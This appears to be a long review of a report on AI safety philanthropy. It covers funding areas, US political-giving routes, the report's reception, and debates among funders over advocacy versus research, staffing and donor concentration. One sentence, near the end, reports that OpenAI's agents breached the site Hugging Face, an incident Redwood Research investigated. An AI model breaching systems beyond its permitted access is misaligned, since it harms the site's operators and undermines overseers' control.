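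The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statement to one written by a group member acting as mediator 56% of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population. But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were not professionals. The participants also had little to lose by agreeing, unlike a company or government that is asked to give up power. Someone who controlled the machine could bias its statements, so it would need auditing.

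Human oversight lets people understand and stop what AI systems do. Anthropic now proposes to publish how well it oversees its own agents, which would give outsiders something to check. Oversight spreads power only if the overseers answer to different people. If they all report to one chief executive, better oversight could strengthen that person's control.

Post-AGI economics is the study of how people would get an income and keep some bargaining power if employers no longer needed them. Researchers might study wider ownership of AI companies, or new kinds of tax. The OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* offers money for independent measurement and forecasting of AI's economic effects, and for institutional options that people can test and revise. The foundation's wealth is mostly a stake in OpenAI, so there is still a strong case for other donors to fund research on who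 should own and tax such companies.

### Talent and infrastructure

All of this work needs people, and the summary mentions training programmes and technical staff for government. MATS, for example, pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in Congress and federal agencies. Officials who understand model evaluations can write better rules and are harder for companies to mislead.

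The evidence from 2026 supports this bet fairly well. Money is growing faster than anyone can train experienced staff, and the American and British AI institutes have struggled to keep theirs. Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation* compares funding new organisations to venture capital, where a few very large successes matter most. A funder therefore has to back many attempts, and Pathways AI expects a shortage of talent at every stage, from founders to the "general managers" who would run each subfield. Those managers are the hardest to train quickly, because a short course can turn a good programmer into a junior researcher, but learning to supervise thirty researchers takes years of experience.

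### Political giving and impact investing

John gives political giving and impact investing a chapter of their own, outside the five areas. A donor who wants to change a law has several legal routes in the United States:

| Route | What it allows | Tax deduction | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Research, education, limited lobbying; no support for candidates | Usually | Usually not |
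| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited lobbying; some election work, if it isn't the main activity | No | Usually not |
| Super PAC | Unlimited election spending, without coordinating with candidates | No | Yes |
| Candidate's campaign | Direct support, up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26 | No | Yes, above $200 |

Charities can lobby more than many donors realise. Most can choose a test that lets them spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget on lobbying, and a declining share of the rest. A charity with a budget of $728,000, the amount EIP spent in 2024, could spend about $134,000 on lobbying.

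The lost deduction is the main cost of the other routes. A donor in the top federal tax bracket saves roughly 35 cents for each dollar given to charity, so a $1 million gift costs the donor about $650,000. For the same personal cost, an advocacy group would get only $650,000, so it would have to accomplish about 1.5 times as much per dollar to be the better choice. The EA Forum post *Stop donating to AI safety research* recommends advocacy groups even without the deduction. Donors with shares that have risen in value can usually give them to a 501(c)(4) without paying capital gains tax. Giving to a campaign doesn't avoid that tax, as a reader's correction on Transformer explains.

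In August 2025, technology executives and investors who oppose AI regulation launched a political network with more than $100 million, according to a Center for AI Safety newsletter stored by Longterm Wiki. That is more than Longview directed to AI safety in all of 2025. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. Both sums date from before the November 2026 midterms, so neither is a campaign total. Some supporters of AI safety have also given through groups that don't name their donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects to this, partly because voters need to know who is influencing elections.

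Impact investing means buying a stake in a company partly for the good it does. It suits products that customers will pay for, such as far-UVC lamps or security software, but is a poor fit for basic alignment research. To do good, the investment has to give the company money it couldn't otherwise get on similar terms. Buying listed shares from another investor rarely does that, but an early investment in a start-up might. A US private foundation can count some of these investments towards the 5% of its assets that it must generally pay out each year, if their main purpose is charitable and not profit. Shares in a leading AI company are a more awkward choice, because the donor would profit from the race that the grants are meant to make safer.

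### Choosing among the areas

The Fund's page and John's published summaries list the five areas in the same order, with alignment science first, but they don't rank the areas, suggest how to divide a budget, or estimate cost-effectiveness. Such estimates would be mostly guesswork for interpretability or treaty verification, but without estimates, a donor can't tell whether John would prefer another $1 million for air cleaning or for model audits. Donors who insist on measurable results will tend to choose air cleaning, whether or not pandemics are the largest threat.

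The getting-started appendix gives new donors names to start with, but where their money is already held limits what they can fund. Most private foundations and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts that a donor pays into and directs later) can give little or nothing to political advocacy. Someone who wants to fund lobbying should therefore decide how much to set aside for it before moving the rest into a foundation. Donors who don't want to choose between areas can leave that to the Fund.

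## How was it received, and what do others in AI safety funding dispute?

Geoffrey Hinton's endorsement is the most prominent public response to The Foundation Layer, and nearly the only one. No detailed review seems to have appeared on the EA Forum or LessWrong, the two discussion sites where people in AI safety usually argue about funding. No donor seems to have credited the report for a gift, and the Fund does not appear in the *AI safety funder bulletin*.

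This silence is weak evidence either way. Most reasoning about grants happens in private, as a commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* says. If a wealthy family read John's report and gave $5 million to an alignment lab, the public might never find out why.

Hinton shares John's view that donors matter. "Philanthropy is very important for AI safety right now," he says in the January 2026 University of Toronto article *What happens when AI is smarter than us?* He complains that philanthropists pay for most of the safety work, while companies put 99% of their investment into making models smarter and 1% into safety. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because large technology companies spent several hundred billion dollars on AI in 2025. One percent of that would be several billion, compared with about half a billion from the funders in the bulletin. Hinton may have meant the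 1% loosely. But if companies do spend more on safety than donors do, the main advantage of donors' money is its independence.

The article announces a gift from Good Ventures that supports Hinton's work as a public ambassador for AI safety. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The couple are also the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which has supported EIP. So their money has supported both the report's best-known endorser and its author's employer. Nothing suggests that this influenced Hinton, who began warning the public about AI in 2023. His endorsement is good evidence that a leading scientist takes the danger seriously, but he is not an expert on which grants work.

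People in the field have argued far more about AI safety giving in general than about The Foundation Layer. They weren't responding to John, but three of their disagreements affect his advice.

### Research or political advocacy

*Stop donating to AI safety research* argues for advocacy because research only reduces risk if companies use it, and competition gives them little reason to adopt anything that slows them down or cuts their profits. A law could make safety measures compulsory for all of them and give researchers more time. Yet the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the biggest 501(c)(4) for AI safety spent $310,000. *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, another donor's account, also describes policy and advocacy as much more neglected than technical research.

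The lobbying comparison is uneven because more than 500 organisations lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, many presumably about subsidies, copyright or government contracts, while the $310,000 is one group's spending. But even if the industry spent only a tenth of its money resisting safety rules, that would be over thirty times the group's spending.

The post's evidence about grants is weaker. It counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, but its author had found them by searching the list for the word "policy". A reader named five more recipients of over $1 million, including the research centre GovAI. The author conceded the point, but replied that all five seemed to be charities, which can do only limited lobbying. So lobbying has had little support, though policy research has had a decent amount. Another reader objected to dividing groups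 by tax status, because charities such as PauseAI and Palisade also campaign and are also short of money. If that's right, the Fund could pay for some neglected advocacy within the legal limits on charities.

Funding for elections has changed faster than funding for lobbying. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) write that by October 2026 Leading the Future, the $100 million network against AI regulation, was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter. They call AI safety PACs "a major funding force". This weakens the claim that political work is badly underfunded, at least during a campaign.

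After the election, somebody still has to follow each bill through Congress. *Stop donating to AI safety research* gives the example of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers fill American orders before selling to "countries of concern". The Senate passed it as part of a defence bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final version after Nvidia lobbied against it.

The best reply in defense of research is that a law can only require what people know how to do. For example, a rule that companies must prove their models safe achieves little if no test can prove it. Research results are also easier to check, whereas lobbying is opaque and outsiders struggle to tell who is good at it. The post cites an estimate by Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises political donors, that gifts to politicians and PACs do about five times as much good as gifts to the best advocacy groups. The post's author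 hasn't verified this estimate.

Research and advocacy both need money, but they compete for it less than the argument implies, because foundations can fund research but mostly can't fund lobbying, while individuals can fund either. Some individuals lose no tax benefit by choosing advocacy, since US donors no longer get a deduction for gifts worth up to 0.5% of their income. Someone who earns $3 million and gives $15,000 pays the same tax either way. Individuals who are willing to act politically should therefore probably give more to advocacy than John's five areas suggest, and treat his separate chapter on political giving as part of the main plan.

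### Money, or people who can use it

Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, warns that making the most of the new AI wealth will take a huge amount of work. At the scale she describes, the money could support 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, which researches charities. Her essay prompted a debate in July 2026 between Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, which the magazine published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*

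Berger thinks philanthropy as a whole could absorb another $40 billion a year, though spending it would take the equivalent of five Gates Foundations. Americans already give around $600 billion a year, so this would be an increase of about 7%. He expects the increase in AI safety funding to be historically large, and that field has far fewer organisations to receive the money.

Reich doubts that the money will come so quickly. He puts giving by the wealthy at about 1% to 1.5% a year, while Ransohoff assumes 10%. On assets of $400 billion, 1.5% would be $6 billion a year instead of $40 billion. This comparison may be unfair to Ransohoff, because her 10% applies to money already set aside for charity, while his rate appears to apply to personal wealth. But setting money aside doesn't guarantee that anyone spends it soon. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout, and the firms that hold them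 earn fees for as long as the money stays. Berger replies that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average. Reich accepts that the average is high, but points out that the industry doesn't publish account-level figures, so some donors may be leaving their money untouched for decades.

Staffing is a more immediate limit. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts roughly 110 people working on AI safety at its eleven funders. If those funders give away the $1.78 billion expected in 2026, they will average about $16 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has two people to give away an expected $250 million.

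Some evidence suggests that more staff would help. Coefficient Giving tripled the size of its technical safety team in about a year, and the team's grants grew almost proportionally, to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works there, reported that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If strong proposals had been running out, the extra money would probably have gone to weaker ones and done less good per dollar. However, the organisation was judging its own grants, and the trend may not continue if the team triples again.

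Organisations are scarce too. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, was advertising through *Project Tailwind* for founders to start new organisations and take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Funders rarely need to advertise for founders when they have enough good applicants.

Some critics think the shortage is partly imaginary. *Silicon Valley Can't See Half the Social Sector* is a sceptical reply to Ransohoff, and other readers of her essay objected that the United States has over a million charities, most of them small, that could use a larger grant immediately. This is a good objection for philanthropy in general, but it is less persuasive for AI safety, because charities such as food banks can't do technical work like auditing frontier models.

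John's fifth area, talent and infrastructure, is the obvious response, but expanding quickly is risky. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX promised large sums for AI safety, and people left their jobs to start organisations. FTX collapsed within months, and the newcomers had to compete for the remaining funding. Donors who fund new organisations should therefore commit for several years.

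Despite the shortage of staff, Berger advises donors with cash on hand to spend it faster, partly because the gaps that are cheapest to fill may be gone once the new money arrives, and partly to build organisations that can use that money.

### Who should decide

AI safety depends heavily on one funder. By the bulletin's figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. When it loses interest in a subject, the work may stop. *Stop donating to AI safety research* mentions that Coefficient Giving had ended support for many Republican-leaning think tanks by January 2025. It may have had good reasons, but AI policy will need votes from both parties.

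John's answer is to invite donors of every political and strategic leaning. Coefficient Giving also wants more independent donors, and has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to them are two to five times as cost-effective as its own least valuable AI safety grants. But if new donors all rely on the same few advisers instead of their own judgement, they will bring the field more money without adding much variety of opinion.

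Lightcone Commons, a platform that started making grants in 2026, tries to separate funding from evaluation. Evaluators vet the applications, and each funder chooses which evaluators to trust, then splits the cost of a grant with others who like the same project. No funder has to promise money in advance. The design should make it easier for unusual donors to find unusual projects, although Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, already two of the field's main donors, supplied some of the initial money.

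A second worry is that much of the new wealth comes from the companies that safety groups are supposed to watch. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a breach of the AI site Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The OpenAI Foundation seems unlikely to be as keen to fund such an investigation. Anthropic's employees will give their own money and may be more open-minded, but they also have friends and shares at the company. Anthropic's relations with part of the safety movement have already turned bitter, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Groups that expect to criticise AI companies need some donors whose wealth comes from elsewhere.

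The same dependence exposes the field to a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Claude put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily invested in AI, so the older donors might have less to give at the same time as the new ones. Another commenter suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would matter less if AI had stalled. That reasoning fits a crash caused by a technical slowdown, but a price war or a hostile government could ruin a company while AI kept improving, and the field would then lose its money when it most needed it.

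Reich regards large-scale philanthropy as a use of private wealth to gain public influence, and thinks it deserves scrutiny even when the donor means well. His example is Bill Gates, who watched a documentary about a school curriculum while exercising and decided to try it in the United States. Few people with an idea about schools can pay to test it on other people's children and get a tax subsidy for doing so. Reich wants donors to fund long experiments and then ask the public, usually through a legislature, to adopt the ones that work.

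Berger sees large gifts as an extension of ordinary ones, in which people act on their own idea of a better world. He also argues that elections leave some people out. For example, those who would benefit most from a malaria vaccine can't vote in the United States and have too little money to interest drug companies. The argument also extends to future generations, the subject of John's dissertation. Reich accepts that donors can help people whom governments neglect, but he doesn't think donors deserve a tax break for expressing their values. Asterisk, which published the debate, discloses that it receives funding from Coefficient Giving.

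Much of John's list would pass Reich's test. Governments can act on a trial of germ-killing lamps or ignore it, and a method for verifying treaties is useless until governments agree to a treaty. Funding work on concentration of power is more awkward, because a few very rich people would be choosing how to prevent a small group from having too much control. Publishing the grants and the reasons for them would help.

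John has his own conflict of interest, since he recommends five areas and manages a fund that pays for work in them. Effective Institutions Project (EIP) discloses this on the Fund's donation page, and the arrangement is common; Longview, for example, also advises donors and runs funds it can direct them to. An adviser who has studied a field for years will want to fund what he thinks best, and John's appendix recommends other funds and advisers too. Still, a donor considering a large gift to the Fund should ask what grants it has made and whether EIP keeps a share of each donation. A second opinion from an adviser who doesn't run a fund would cost little compared with the gift.

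### How other funders' priorities differ

The bulletin's descriptions of other funders show where John's list is conventional and where it is not:

| Funder | Overlap with John's areas | Other interests |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Safety controls built into hardware | Speed limits on AI, liability laws, off-switches |
| Macroscopic | Preventing misuse | AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
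| Longview Philanthropy | Safety of the most advanced AI | Digital minds |
| OpenAI Foundation | Biosecurity, model safety | Wider cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people |

The largest strategic difference is over whether to slow AI down. The Survival and Flourishing Fund follows the priorities of Tallinn, who wants to restrict AI development directly, whereas work in most of John's areas would prepare society for AI that companies keep building. Tools for verifying treaties could serve either plan. Longview and Macroscopic also fund work on AI consciousness and welfare, which John leaves out of his five areas.

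Founders Pledge shares John's interest in testing models but puts more hope in public regulators. The Long-Term Future Fund differs mainly in scale. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. A donor with $50 million to give would struggle to find these recipients alone.
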